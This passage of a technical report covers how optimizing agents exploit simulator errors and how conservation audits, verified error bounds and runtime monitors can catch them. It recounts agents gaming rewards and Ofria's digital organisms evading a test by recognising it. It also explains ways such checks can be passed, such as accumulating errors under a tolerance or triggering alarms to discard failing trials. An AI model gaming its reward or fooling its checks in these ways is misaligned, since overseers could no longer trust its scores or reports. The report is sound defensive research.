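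The agent can take this energy in two ways. If the limb's motion repeats exactly, the motor gets more energy from softening the spring than it uses to stiffen it. If the agent instead makes both switches at the same position, the motor does no net work and the limb speeds up. Reversing the two stiffnesses would lose energy, but an optimizer would discard that version.

This happens because semi-implicit Euler's stored velocity lags half a step behind its position. A change in stiffness therefore affects the motion as if it had happened half a step earlier, when the limb was in a slightly different position from the one used to calculate the motor's work.

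The error helps an agent only if its score or battery depends on energy. Otherwise, the agent can legitimately use the motor to add energy to the limb. Shortening the time step h reduces the gain only in proportion to h.

Another symplectic method, velocity Verlet, removes this exploit when the agent switches between only two stiffnesses. It applies half of each step's push before moving the body and half afterwards, so at a switch the limb gets half a push from the old spring and half from the new one. The spurious energy per closed cycle is then exactly zero. An agent that cycles through three or more stiffnesses can still gain energy, but the gain shrinks as h². *A fundamental derivation of two Boris solvers and the Ge-Marsden theorem* (Chin, 2021) describes the method as symplectic, time-symmetric and second-order.

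| Integrator | What it conserves at a fixed stiffness | Gain from two stiffnesses | Gain from three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-implicit Euler | v² + ω²x² − hω²xv | Proportional to h | Proportional to h |
| Velocity Verlet | v² + ω²x² − h²ω⁴x²/4 | None | Proportional to h² |
| Energy–momentum | v² + ω²x² | None | None |

### Accounting for the agent's work

An agent's motors legitimately add and remove energy, so the simulator should satisfy an energy balance in which the change in the simulated body's energy equals the work done on it minus its losses.

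Variational integrators can include motors by using the discrete Lagrange–d'Alembert principle, which adds a term for outside forces to the condition on the action. In *Controlled Lagrangians and Stabilization of Discrete Mechanical Systems I* (2007), this term approximates the impulse that a force delivers between two computed positions. *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control* (2008) splits the force between the two ends of the step. Momentum then changes by exactly the impulses that the simulator applies. A motor inside a robot pushes equally in opposite directions on the two parts it connects, so it cannot change the robot's total momentum, whatever the agent does. In a simulator with this property throughout, including in its contact solver, Sims's creatures could not have moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles. But the principle does not give an exact energy balance.

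Discrete gradient methods prevent exploits. They generalise the force formula used by energy–momentum integrators and work well with port-Hamiltonian models, which describe a system by its stored energy, its losses, and the ports, such as motors, through which energy enters and leaves. *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) applies discrete gradients to these models to try to preserve passivity, the property that a system can store or use up energy but never produce it. The paper also studies how to connect simpler systems without losing this property, which matters for robots built from many parts.

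Later work extended the exact balance to more realistic machines. Some earlier methods achieved it only when the energy was a quadratic function of the state, as in an ideal spring. *Structure-Preserving Time Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems via Discrete Gradient Pairs* (2023) covers systems whose inertia depends on their position, such as a robot arm that is harder to swing when extended. *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* (2025) adds systems with algebraic constraints, which can describe rigid joints.

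A passivity guarantee is much stronger than a conservation theorem because it covers every possible sequence of actions. Engineers who build haptic devices, motorised handles that let people feel virtual objects, have long needed such a guarantee. If a computer calculates the force of a virtual wall only every T seconds, a person pushing on the handle can draw energy from the wall and make it vibrate. *Passivity Analysis of Discrete-time Counterparts of the Bilateral Controlled Teleoperation Systems* (2020) gives the condition that prevents this:

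b > KT/2 + B

Here b is the handle's physical damping, K is the wall's stiffness and B is the wall's simulated damping. At 1,000 updates a second, if the wall has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and no simulated damping, the handle needs more than 5 newton-seconds per metre of physical damping. Below that limit, certain hand movements can extract energy from the wall, much as the agent does from its adjustable spring.

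### Tests of real engines

*Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) introduces a physics engine of the same name, which uses a variational integrator, and compares it with the MuJoCo of the time. In the test, random torques drove the joints of a simulated "astronaut", a humanoid floating without gravity or contact, for one second. Dojo conserved linear and angular momentum to machine precision. In the 100 seconds after the motors stopped, its energy oscillated slightly, less so with shorter time steps, but did not drift. MuJoCo's energy and momentum drifted at every step size tested, from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds.

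MuJoCo can drift even though it offered semi-implicit Euler, because it describes a robot by its joint angles, and semi-implicit Euler is not generally symplectic in those coordinates. The proof for the spring assumes constant mass and a force that depends only on position, but a robot's inertia changes as its joint angles change. Dojo tracks the position of every body separately and enforces the joints as constraints, so its integrator may not account for all of the difference in momentum.

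The test shows that a simulator can conserve momentum while a controller is active. It shows less about energy, because Howell and colleagues measured energy drift only after the motors had stopped. Random torques are also a weak test of what an agent could achieve by searching for torques that increase its reward.

SimBenchmark, an older comparison of five engines, tested similar properties on a simulated ANYmal robot. The developers of RaiSim, one of the five engines, created the benchmark, but RaiSim did not win either of the ANYmal tests that measured energy and momentum.

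| Engine | Energy in free fall | Momentum with contacts |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 5 | 4 |
| MuJoCo, semi-implicit Euler | 3 | 2 |
| RaiSim | 4 | 3 |
| Bullet | 3 | 2 |
| ODE | 2 | 5 |
| DART | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are SimBenchmark's ratings, which reflect both speed and accuracy, with 5 the best. The energy test drops the robot with its motors and contacts switched off. Runge-Kutta did best, although it is not symplectic, because it is very accurate over a short, smooth fall. SimBenchmark's *ANYmal momentum test* attributes ODE's result to the engine's use of separate coordinates for every body, a design choice Dojo also made later.

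Even a momentum-conserving method can gain or lose momentum because of rounding. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulator that represents solid objects as groups of particles. At each step, the simulator moves the particles back into the object's original shape. This conserves momentum in exact arithmetic, but with 32-bit numbers small errors build up. The researchers added a correction that measures momentum before and after the reshaping and restores the difference.

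They then removed the correction for linear momentum and pushed a 4-kilogram box across a floor. After two seconds the box was only 3 centimetres from its correct position, so a short test could easily have missed the fault. After ten seconds it was 3.95 metres away. Its momentum was wrong by 6.88 kilogram-metres per second, more than half of the 13 that the push should have given it. With the full correction, the errors were close to zero.

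### Contact, friction and changing steps

The guarantees are weakest when bodies collide, because backward error analysis assumes smooth forces and a hard collision changes velocity almost instantly. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, balls should have bounced forever with constant energy, but errors in the contact impulses made them slowly gain it. The engines also correct for overlapping bodies by adding artificial forces that conserve neither energy nor momentum, so the testers turned this correction off.

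Once two bodies overlap, it is hard for a simulator to conserve energy. Beker, Geist and Martius (2026) point out in *Lodos* that removing an existing overlap requires adding energy to the system. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) shows a MuJoCo example in which a small sphere struck a block at an angle, and the block then repeatedly sank into the ground while its kinetic energy rose rapidly.

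The simulator Dojo combines a variational integrator with a strict contact solver. When Howell and colleagues dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a floor in MuJoCo, its feet sank 28 millimetres into it with a step of 0.01 seconds and 46 millimetres with a step of 0.001 seconds. In Dojo, the feet stayed just above the floor at every step size. But Dojo has to solve a harder problem at each step, with no guarantee of finding a solution. A proof about the motion that Dojo's equations specify does not apply to a step where the solver fails.

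Friction removes energy, so a simulator should remove the right amount. Beker and colleagues note that the softened contact equations in common simulators let every object slip eventually. When a box creeps down a gentle slope, friction dissipates the gravitational energy it loses, so the energy balance can be correct even though a real box would stay still. An agent rewarded for moving the box downhill would gain from this without breaking any conservation law.

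Adaptive time steps can also add energy, because semi-implicit Euler's modified energy depends on the step size h. Changing h therefore has much the same effect as switching the spring. Suppose a limb swings five times a second, and the simulator uses steps of 0.01 seconds while xv is rising and 0.005 seconds while it is falling. The same calculation as before shows the limb's energy growing by about 38 per cent per swing, even though either step alone would keep it bounded. An agent that can influence the step, as Cheney's soft robots could, might find such a pattern. *Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics* (2019) confirms that symplectic methods generally stop preserving energy when the step varies, while the paper's discrete gradient method still conserves it.

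*CENIC* instead varies the time step to keep the estimated position error below a tolerance. Its developers tested two versions on a ball that should bounce without losing energy. Halving the step cuts the energy error to about a quarter in the second-order version and about half in the first-order one. But the second-order version is worse at damping the fast vibrations of stiff contacts, and the developers found the first-order version more effective in practice.

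### Exploits that balance the books

Some exploits would work even if the integrator conserved energy and momentum perfectly. A body that tunnels through a wall keeps all its energy and momentum. A robot with an impossibly strong motor can also satisfy the energy balance, because the simulator counts the motor's work correctly but allows too much of it.

The seekers that surfed on boxes broke conservation of momentum because their push was specified as one-sided, not because of the integrator. A variational integrator would have applied that push exactly as specified, and the seekers would still have reached the shelter.

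## Can conservation checks on the chosen trajectory expose an exploit?

Researchers who cannot change a simulator's integrator can still check its output. Once a search has chosen a trajectory, a separate program can go through the recorded states and calculate, for each step:

unexplained energy = change in stored energy − work done by motors + losses

Stored energy includes kinetic energy, gravitational potential energy and the energy in compressed springs. Losses are the energy that friction and damping remove. The result should be zero, and a positive number means energy appeared without a source.

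The program can check momentum in a similar way:

unexplained momentum = change in momentum − h × (weight + forces from the floor and walls)

The check leaves out a robot's own motors because they cannot change its total momentum. For angular momentum, the check uses torques about a fixed point instead of forces. It is strictest when the robot is in the air because, without air resistance, only the robot's weight can change its momentum, and its angular momentum about its centre of mass must stay constant.

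Simpler checks cover some errors that these balances miss:

- Overlap between bodies should stay below a limit, set slightly above what the contact solver allows in normal use.
- Friction should never exceed the friction coefficient times the normal force, or speed up a body that is sliding on a fixed floor.
- No body should move faster than the available energy allows. If a 1-kilogram robot starts with 5 joules and its motors have done 15 joules of work, it cannot exceed 6.3 metres per second.
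- Each position should change by the velocity times the time step. A body that rounding has frozen in place keeps its energy and momentum but fails this check.

### A push from the ground

Cheney's vibrating robots gained energy when their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. Nobody has published the forces on those cells, but the earlier example of a 1-kilogram part landing on springy ground shows what an audit would find. The part lands at 2 metres per second with the motors idle, and the time step is 0.01 seconds. The table ignores the part's weight, which has little effect on the results.

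| State | Energy of motion | Energy in the ground's spring | Unexplained energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the ground | 2 J | 0 J | None |
| 2 centimetres deep | 2 J | 20 J | +20 J |
| Thrown clear | 162 J | 0 J | +140 J |

The audit flags the part as soon as it appears inside the ground, one step before the launch. The momentum check flags nothing, because the ground's push accounts for the part's upward motion.

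The energy audit must not count the ground's push as outside work, because that work would equal the energy the part gains and every launch would pass. Fixed ground can absorb energy, or store and return it, but it cannot supply any.

Box surfing would produce the opposite result. Energy would balance if the audit counted the agent's push on itself as motor work, but momentum would not, because no floor or wall supplies the push. After two seconds, a 100-newton push would leave 200 kilogram-metres per second of momentum unexplained.

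### Why the winner needs its own audit

Checking a random sample of trajectories is a poor substitute for checking the chosen one. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers an error. A random sample of a thousand would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a candidate. A search through a million candidates would include about ten, and if the error raises the score, the chosen trajectory will probably be one of them.

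A controller that has to work from many starting states needs to be audited over several trials. The Q*bert exploit worked in only 8 of 30 games, so auditing a single game would miss it 73 per cent of the time, and auditing ten would miss it about 4 per cent of the time.

The audit should also cover the run that earned the score, not just a separate test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves there. When he randomized the inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He solved the problem by tracking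 copying rates along each line of descent and removing organisms in real time.

### How a small tolerance adds up

Rounding and finite time steps leave a small residual even when there is no exploit, so an audit needs a tolerance. But errors within a small per-step tolerance can add up. With a limit of 1 millijoule per step and 250 steps per second, an agent could gain 2.5 joules in ten seconds without exceeding the limit, enough to lift 1 kilogram by 25 centimetres.

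Limiting the running total of the energy errors as well leaves much less to exploit. If ordinary errors are random, each about 1 millijoule up or down, they mostly cancel, and their total after 2,500 steps is typically about √2,500 = 50 millijoules. A limit of 200 millijoules would rarely flag a robot that isn't exploiting the simulator, but would catch a steady gain of 1 millijoule per step in less than a second. A 1-kilogram robot could then gain at most about 2 centimetres of height. The limit on single steps is still useful, because an integrator that adds energy at some times and removes it at others can bring the total back to zero.

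Errors in how the audit calculates work can be as large as its tolerance. Suppose a motor pushes a 1-kilogram block with 10 newtons, so that the block gains 0.04 metres per second in each 4-millisecond step. Calculating the work from the speed at the start of the step underestimates it by 0.8 millijoules. Using the average of the starting and final speeds gives the exact answer. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael use this average in their energy balance for motor-driven systems because its error per step shrinks as h³ instead of h², where h is the step length.

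All the recorded quantities must also come from the same moment. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that Reacher, a standard robot-arm task, combines joint angles from the end of a step with a fingertip position from slightly earlier. The mismatch is only a few parts in a billion, and one extra function call removes it.

### Tolerances in engineering

Engineers who simulate car crashes already use energy audits. Under the National Academies' *Procedures for Verification and Validation of Computer Simulations* (2011), a simulated crash into a roadside barrier must meet every item on a list of energy and mass limits. The list includes mass because crash programs sometimes make small parts heavier so that they can take longer time steps. *Benchmark Cases*, a chapter of the same work, applies the list to a 2,000-kilogram pickup truck that hits a guardrail at 101.5 kilometres per hour. The total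 energy changed by 1.3 per cent, within the 10 per cent limit.

A tolerance of ten per cent of the truck's initial energy allows an error large enough to lift the truck about 4 metres. That may be acceptable for predicting one crash, but it is far too loose for a search that could design a barrier to exploit it.

Altair's *Computation Checks*, from the manual for the crash solver Radioss, allows a simulation to lose energy but, with brief exceptions, not to gain it. The loss should be below 15 per cent at the end, or 5 per cent for a good model. This check would catch most energy exploits, but not those that benefit from lost energy.

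*PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write physics simulations, reads the position and speed of every object at every step. Momentum in a collision may change by up to 5 per cent, and a falling object's acceleration must be within 5 per cent of gravity. A search that gained 5 per cent in every collision would double an object's momentum in about 14 collisions. For soft bodies and fluids, the benchmark checks that energy never rises, speeds stay bounded and objects do not overlap.

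### How well detection works

Detecting physics errors from video alone is unreliable. The PhysiXFails dataset, which Li and colleagues released in July 2025, pairs 500 faulty game clips with 500 normal ones. Besides the faults in gravity and Newton's laws, 13.8 per cent of the faulty clips show impossible bodies or postures, such as a racing mechanic with no head. Another 13.2 per cent show objects passing into or through each other, and the remaining 4.8 per cent involve fluids, air, heat, light or materials.

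The best detector combined Google's Gemini model with prompts from DEVIL, a video-evaluation method. It classified 69.2 per cent of the clips correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. It found 62 per cent of the faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of the normal ones. If only one clip in 100 were faulty, about 97 per cent of its flags would be false alarms. With different prompts, Gemini reached 89.5 per cent on the separate task of identifying which law a clip broke, so the choice of prompt seems to matter a lot.

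The detectors had no access to masses, forces or motor commands, so these figures do not measure how well an energy audit would work. About 81 per cent of the faulty clips show errors in gravity, Newton's laws or collisions, and an audit inside the engine could check for many of these. Few developers seem to have such tools. In the same study's survey of 32 developers, 84 per cent relied on watching the simulation at least sometimes, and 87.5 per cent said physics errors are hard to see.

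Checks that read the simulator's state have done better on simple machines. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in Acrobot and Reacher, such as a wrong mass or a missing term in the equations. Their method detected all 15 and identified which physical relation each had broken, with no false alarms on the two correct versions. After they added a little measurement noise, it detected 12. Comparing each faulty simulator with a correct one from the same starting states also detected all 15, but did not identify the broken relations. Their method does not cover walking robots with many contacts, which is a serious gap because many known exploits involve contact.

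### Learned simulators

A learned simulator can predict motion accurately and still fail an energy-conservation check. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict the motion of a thrown object, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. The predictions were accurate, but their energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the reference motions. These ratios are so large partly because the reference energies were almost constant. Still, for a 1-kilogram pendulum 1 metre long, the fluctuation was about 0.023 joules, which is enough to lift the weight 2.3 millimetres and would fail a millijoule tolerance.

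The auditor also needs to know the formula for energy. When Bukowski and colleagues trained a network only to find some quantity that stays constant, the quantities it found for the pendulum and the spring had almost no correlation with energy. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, had more success with a model trained on pendulum video. A search without energy labels found an energy-like quantity that the model approximately conserved from step to step but that drifted over longer predictions. Adjusting the model's state to bring this quantity back towards its starting value reduced prediction error in all three frictionless models tested.

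Such corrections can also make predictions worse. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, forcing the predicted joint angles to follow the predicted joint speeds multiplied the long-run error by 2.3. That relation is only approximate at 50 steps per second. Forcing the gravity-direction vector to have unit length, which is an exact relation, reduced the error by 3.5 per cent.

The same audit measured how closely each simulator's joint angles followed its joint speeds. Under recorded motor commands, this check ranked 97 simulators in nearly the same order as their long-run errors (rank correlation 0.95). The correlation fell to 0.83 when a trained controller chose the commands. A combined version of the check did no better than chance at flagging individual bad steps.

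### Exploits that pass, and honest motion that fails

Conservation checks cannot detect a limit that the equations leave out, such as a motor's maximum power. They can also miss other errors. A simulated pickup truck crash passed every energy and mass check, but by one set of measures, three of its six recorded motions differed too much from the real crash.

A body that tunnels through a wall also passes the checks, unless the program checks the whole path between states. Other exploits need a different kind of test, such as metamorphic testing, which runs a program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The tester does not need to know the right answer. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) applies this method to learned fluid simulators. For a walking robot, a tester could turn the whole scene by 45 degrees.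 A robot that relied on the extra grip from a four-sided friction limit would lose up to 29 per cent of its total grip, although its energy and momentum would balance in both scenes.

An audit can also pass an exploit because it relies on the faulty code. If the simulator calculates losses as whatever energy is missing, the energy will always balance. The auditor should therefore calculate energy, work and losses separately, from the recorded states and motor commands. It also helps to check both momentum and energy. When Nimble applied a collision impulse twice, momentum would have balanced in a log that recorded the doubled impulse, but an energy check would still have shown the jump in energy. The program must also accept only values within the limit, so that invalid numbers fail, as with Feldt's brake pressures.

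Legitimate impacts can cause false alarms. A ball on a trampoline loses its energy over several steps and then regains most of it. If the audit does not count the energy stored in the trampoline, the rebound looks like energy from nowhere. Comparing the ball's energy before and after the whole contact avoids this but delays the alarm. Filtering flags by type can also reduce false alarms, but it can discard real errors. SimuGuard's detector compares speeds instead of work. On one benchmark, keeping only its flags for deep contacts raised the share that were correct from 30 to 65 per cent, but lost 29 per cent of the real errors.

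### Reject, penalize or repair

Rejecting flagged trajectories is the easiest response, but the score depends on how they are counted. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* reports that dropping flagged episodes raised LingBot-VA's success rate on the five container tasks from 83.1 to 98.0 per cent. That matches its success rate in the repaired engine, so dropping them gave a good estimate for a controller that had not learned to cause the error.

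A search could exploit the same rule. Suppose a controller succeeds in 70 of 100 trials and learns to trigger the alarm in 20 of the 30 it is about to fail. If the scoring program drops those 20 trials, the controller's success rate rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. During a search, the program should therefore give a flagged trial the worst possible score.

A penalty guides the search better than rejection because it shows which candidates are closer to obeying the conservation law. But if the penalty is too small, the exploit still raises the score. One joule lifts a 1-kilogram jumping robot by about 10 centimetres, so if the robot earns a point per centimetre, a penalty of 5 points per joule still leaves a net gain of about 5 points. If the penalty applies only above a tolerance, the search can exploit errors up to that tolerance without penalty. A stricter check that isn't used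 during the search, such as a rerun with a shorter time step, can show how much of the winner's score depends on the exploit.

Only repairing the simulator removes the cause of an exploit. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), AI agents built 25 simulations, and an adversarial agent tried to break each one using only actions the robot could legally take. It found a real defect in about three-quarters of them. The agent that built the simulations repaired the defects, then replayed each attack to confirm that it no longer worked. Ordinary audits also found errors, including one in a welding simulation where the physics engine moved a loose bracket but the heat model left it at its starting position. As a result, the robot could weld the bracket at a position it had already left. The bracket's motion could have passed every energy and momentum check.

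Replaying an old attack does not show that the simulator is safe from new ones. After the physicists corrected their carbon model, the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law. A repair should therefore be followed by a new search and an audit of its result.

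## What must a formal world model guarantee against each kind of error?

An audit can examine a trajectory only after a search has chosen it, whereas a safety proof could cover all possible trajectories in advance. But the proof assumes that its formal world model is correct, so an optimizer that can exploit an error in the model can also invalidate the proof's guarantee.

### A bound for every action

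Because a controller can steer into the rare states where a model is wrong, the bound has to hold whatever the controller does. For a starting state x, a sequence of actions u and a time t, the model must supply a set of states R(x, u, t) such that

actual state at time t ∈ R(x, u, t), for every x, every u and every t up to the time limit

Such a set is a sound over-approximation, meaning it contains every outcome the modelled system can produce. The system is safe if none of these sets includes an unsafe state.

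The sets can err only by including too many outcomes, which cannot raise the score of an optimizer judged on the worst one. Suppose a simulator predicts that one gait will carry a robot 10 metres and another 12, with errors of up to 0.1 metres for the first and 5 metres for the second. A search that compares predictions picks the second gait, while one that compares worst cases picks the first, because its worst case is 9.9 metres and the second's is 7.

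A set of possible outcomes that is too small is dangerous, and an empty set is the most dangerous. If a model allows no outcome after some action, every claim about the outcomes is true, including the claim that the robot never falls. This can happen in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer programs with equations of motion. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) defines safety formulas that cover a motion only while the equations have a solution. If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second. The Navier–Stokes equations can break down too.

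A controller that steered a model into such a breakdown would satisfy any safety formula from then on, much as Feldt's landing programs ended their simulation with an invalid number. The proof must therefore also show that at least one outcome exists for the whole period.

### A program with a proved error bound

Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved an error bound for a short C program that simulates a weight on a spring. They wrote the proof in Coq, software that checks every logical step. The program uses the leapfrog method, another name for velocity Verlet:

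new position = old position + h × old velocity + ½h² × old acceleration  
new velocity = old velocity + ½h × (old acceleration + new acceleration)

The weight starts at rest, 1 unit from the middle, and has an angular frequency of 1 radian per second. The program takes 1,000 steps of 1/32 of a second, enough for about five swings. The proof combines four results:

- With exact arithmetic, one step from a correct state gives an error of at most h³, or about 0.00003.
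- Single-precision rounding adds at most 0.00000014 per step.
- Each step multiplies the existing error by at most σ = 1.0000038.
- The C program performs exactly the floating-point operations that the analysis assumes.

The total error after N steps is then at most

(0.00003 + 0.00000014) × (1 + σ + σ² + … + σᴺ⁻¹)

For 1,000 steps the sum in the second bracket is about 1,002, and Kellison and Appel prove a total bound of 0.0308. Discretization accounts for 0.0306 of this and rounding for 0.00014, so double precision would hardly improve the bound. Halving the time step would cut the bound to about a quarter.

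The rounding bound looks circular, because rounding error depends on how large the position and velocity get, and these depend partly on earlier rounding errors. Kellison and Appel assume that both stay between −1.0041 and 1.0041 and calculate the rounding error on that assumption. They then prove, step by step, that errors of this size cannot push either value outside the range. This also rules out overflow and invalid numbers.

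The result limits how much energy the integrator can create. The energy is proportional to position squared plus velocity squared. This sum starts at 1 and cannot exceed 1.0308², or about 1.06. Explicit Euler with the same step would multiply the energy by 2.65.

The proved bound is about 24 times the actual error. Leapfrog's main error here is that the simulated weight swings too fast by a fraction h²/24, which puts it out of place by about 0.0013 after 31.25 seconds.

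The theorem covers one frequency, one starting point and one step length, and nothing in the system chooses actions. It would not cover a system in which an agent switched the spring's stiffness. It also applies only at the computed times, although the weight can move only about 0.03 units between them. Kellison and Appel write that applying the method to another equation or solver would take substantial effort.

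### Enclosing every trajectory

A world model needs bounds for whole ranges of starting states and actions, and validated solvers can calculate them. The simplest solvers apply interval arithmetic to the equations of motion. They represent the possible states as a box, and at each step they calculate a new box that contains every state the system could reach.

The boxes a solver draws around the possible states can grow even when the uncertainty does not. On a graph of position against velocity, the states of a swinging limb move around a circle. A square of possible states rotates as it moves, and an upright box must be larger than the square to contain it when it is tilted. At the next step, the solver rotates this larger box and draws a still larger one around it. With very short steps, each side of the box grows by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, per full swing, although the true set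 of states stays the same size.

Taylor models largely avoid this. They describe the final state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus a small interval for the remaining error. Because the polynomial links each starting state to its final state, the set of possible states can rotate without growing.

Qian and Platzer show how to check such a model, using the equation in which x grows at a rate of x². Suppose x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25, and the solver proposes that for the next eighth of a second

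x = z + z²t, with an error between −0.125 and 0.125

The check takes every path that fits this description, calculates the growth rate it implies, and adds up the growth from the start. The resulting paths differ from z + z²t by between −0.047 and 0.082. This range lies inside the proposed one, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true path's difference from z + z²t also lies inside the proposed range. The guarantee covers every moment of the step, so a body could not pass through a wall unnoticed between two computed states.

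The programs that calculate these enclosures can have bugs. Qian and Platzer wrote a checker in Lean and tested it on 17 enclosures from three solvers. It accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected enclosure may still be correct, but they also found simple problems where the exact solution exceeds the bounds given by Flow* and by a solver that JuliaReach uses. In one case, Flow* reported a system as safe although it crossed the safety limit by about 0.00000005. A physical error of that size would rarely matter, but a proof that relied on the bound would be invalid.

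Checking took 16 seconds for a two-variable problem with 372 steps, and 31 minutes for one with 134,888 steps. Qian and Platzer also wrote a checker for KeYmaera X, an established theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. That checker took almost nine minutes to check ten steps of the longer problem, and at that rate would take about 80 days to check all of it. The test problems had at most seven variables, whereas a humanoid with 25 joints has about 60.

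Developers can also verify the solver itself, as Immler (2018) did with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*. His solver handles equations with any number of variables, and he used it to confirm the calculations behind Warwick Tucker's proof about chaos. Tucker had found and fixed bugs in his original program for that proof. A checker is more convenient when developers keep changing the solver, because they need to verify only the checker.

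Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot's *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* gives a way to bound the error that any Runge-Kutta method makes in one step. For linear equations, *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (2026) shows that differential dynamic logic can express the necessary proofs, and includes an example with a proved error of about 0.004.

A solver can include an agent's actions by treating each command as an unknown number within the motor's limits. If the robot holds its commands constant between decisions, that number stays fixed until the next decision, when a new unknown replaces it. The enclosure then covers every sequence of commands, including one that switches a spring to collect spurious energy. This makes it much wider, because it must contain the results of commands that no sensible controller would give. If the controller is known,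 the proof can include its rule for choosing commands, which gives a much tighter enclosure.

### Keeping every permitted collision

Contact changes a body's velocity almost instantly, so the polynomials that work for smooth motion no longer fit. A hybrid model alternates between smooth motion and jumps in velocity. When a ball hits the floor, for example, the model can reverse the ball's direction and multiply its speed by a rebound ratio.

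Nobody knows the exact ratio of rebound speed to impact speed for every impact, so a set-valued model uses a range of values. If the ratio lies between 0.5 and 0.8, a ball dropped from 1 metre rises to between 25 and 64 centimetres after the first bounce and between 6 and 41 centimetres after the second. A safety proof has to cover the whole range. Because the ratio never exceeds 1, no bounce off a fixed floor can add energy, which rules out launches like the one of the can in the basket.

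When rigid-body equations have two solutions, as in Painlevé's paradox, the model should keep both. If the equations have no solution, the model needs a broader rule, such as one that lets the surfaces bend slightly, because returning an empty set of outcomes would be dangerous.

Repeated bounces can have the same effect as an empty set. With a rebound ratio of 0.5, the ball dropped from 1 metre makes infinitely many bounces in 1.36 seconds. A model that moves from one bounce to the next never gets past that moment, so any claim about later times holds automatically. One remedy is to allow the ball to come to rest at any time once its bounces are below 1 millimetre.

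If each impact can go two ways, 20 impacts have about a million possible outcomes. A solver can merge these into one larger set, but that set may include unsafe states that no real motion reaches. Differential dynamic logic can express systems with jumps, but Qian and Platzer's checkers cover only smooth motion. Automatic proofs for a walking robot with many contacts are therefore still a long way off.

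### Rounding, grids and code

Proofs about rounding are further advanced. *Trusting Computations* (2012) covers a program that simulates a wave on a grid, and gives this bound on the rounding error after step k at every grid point:

error ≤ 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

The bound is small enough for short runs, but it grows with the square of the number of steps, from about 0.000000009 after 1,000 steps to 0.009 after a million. The researchers checked the proof in Coq, except for one technical lemma that they proved on paper.

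*Formal Proof of a Wave Equation Resolution Scheme* (2010) bounds the grid's own error for the same method and explains that neither this bound nor the rounding bound is enough alone. For fluids with shock waves, *Shock with Confidence* (2025) describes software that proves properties of grid-based solvers, including whether their results are thermodynamically valid. A valid result can still be far from the exact solution, so a safety proof also needs an error bound. The proof must also cover the space between grid points, for example by bounding the solution's slope.

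A proof that code matches its equations handles most implementation bugs. This was the easiest part of Kellison and Appel's work, where matching a 21-line C program to the floating-point analysis took 47 lines of proof. A physics engine with collision detection and parallel processing would take far more. Qian and Platzer instead leave the engine unverified and check its results. A bug can then cause a correct plan to fail the check, but it cannot make an unsafe plan pass unless the checker is also wrong.

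### What the equations leave out

No proof about a set of equations can show that they include everything important. Kellison and Appel leave uncertainty in the model to future work, and validated solvers enclose the solutions of the equations the user supplies. To guard against omissions, a world model has to rely on assumptions that people can read and test.

Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second has to stop before it reaches a wall. Its brakes normally slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 centimetres to stop. If tests on worn brakes and wet floors show deceleration as low as 3, the model should allow any value from 3 to 5, and the robot then needs up to 67 centimetres. The proof should state this assumption, along with any limits on load and slope.

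The search can make a range wrong by choosing actions outside the tested conditions. If engineers measured braking only in a straight line, a controller that brakes in a tight turn may do worse than the range's limit of 3. Probabilities also suit only facts that the controller can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather, and not rare errors that a search can trigger every time. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, asks for models that can express both probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability.

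A runtime monitor can check the assumptions while the machine operates. It compares each measurement with the predicted set and hands control to a simpler backup controller if the measurement falls outside that set. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together. A monitor would quickly expose a box-surfing plan on a real robot, because the box would not move as predicted.

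If the robot's brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop. A monitor that detects the problem 67 centimetres from the wall is too late for those brakes to prevent a crash. The backup should depend on different assumptions from the main controller, for instance by using a separate emergency brake, and the monitor should test the brakes before the robot needs them.

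### When uncertainty grows

Even with perfect equations, a prediction gets worse over time if small differences grow. Suppose they grow exponentially at a rate of 5 per second, so an initial uncertainty is multiplied by e⁵ᵗ after t seconds. An uncertainty of 1 millimetre becomes 15 centimetres after one second and 22 metres after two. A valid enclosure must be at least that wide, because some of the true trajectories end up that far apart.

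Better sensors help only a little. If the robot can tolerate an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, a measurement accurate to 1 millimetre keeps the uncertainty within that limit for 0.92 seconds. A measurement accurate to 0.1 millimetres extends this to 1.38 seconds.

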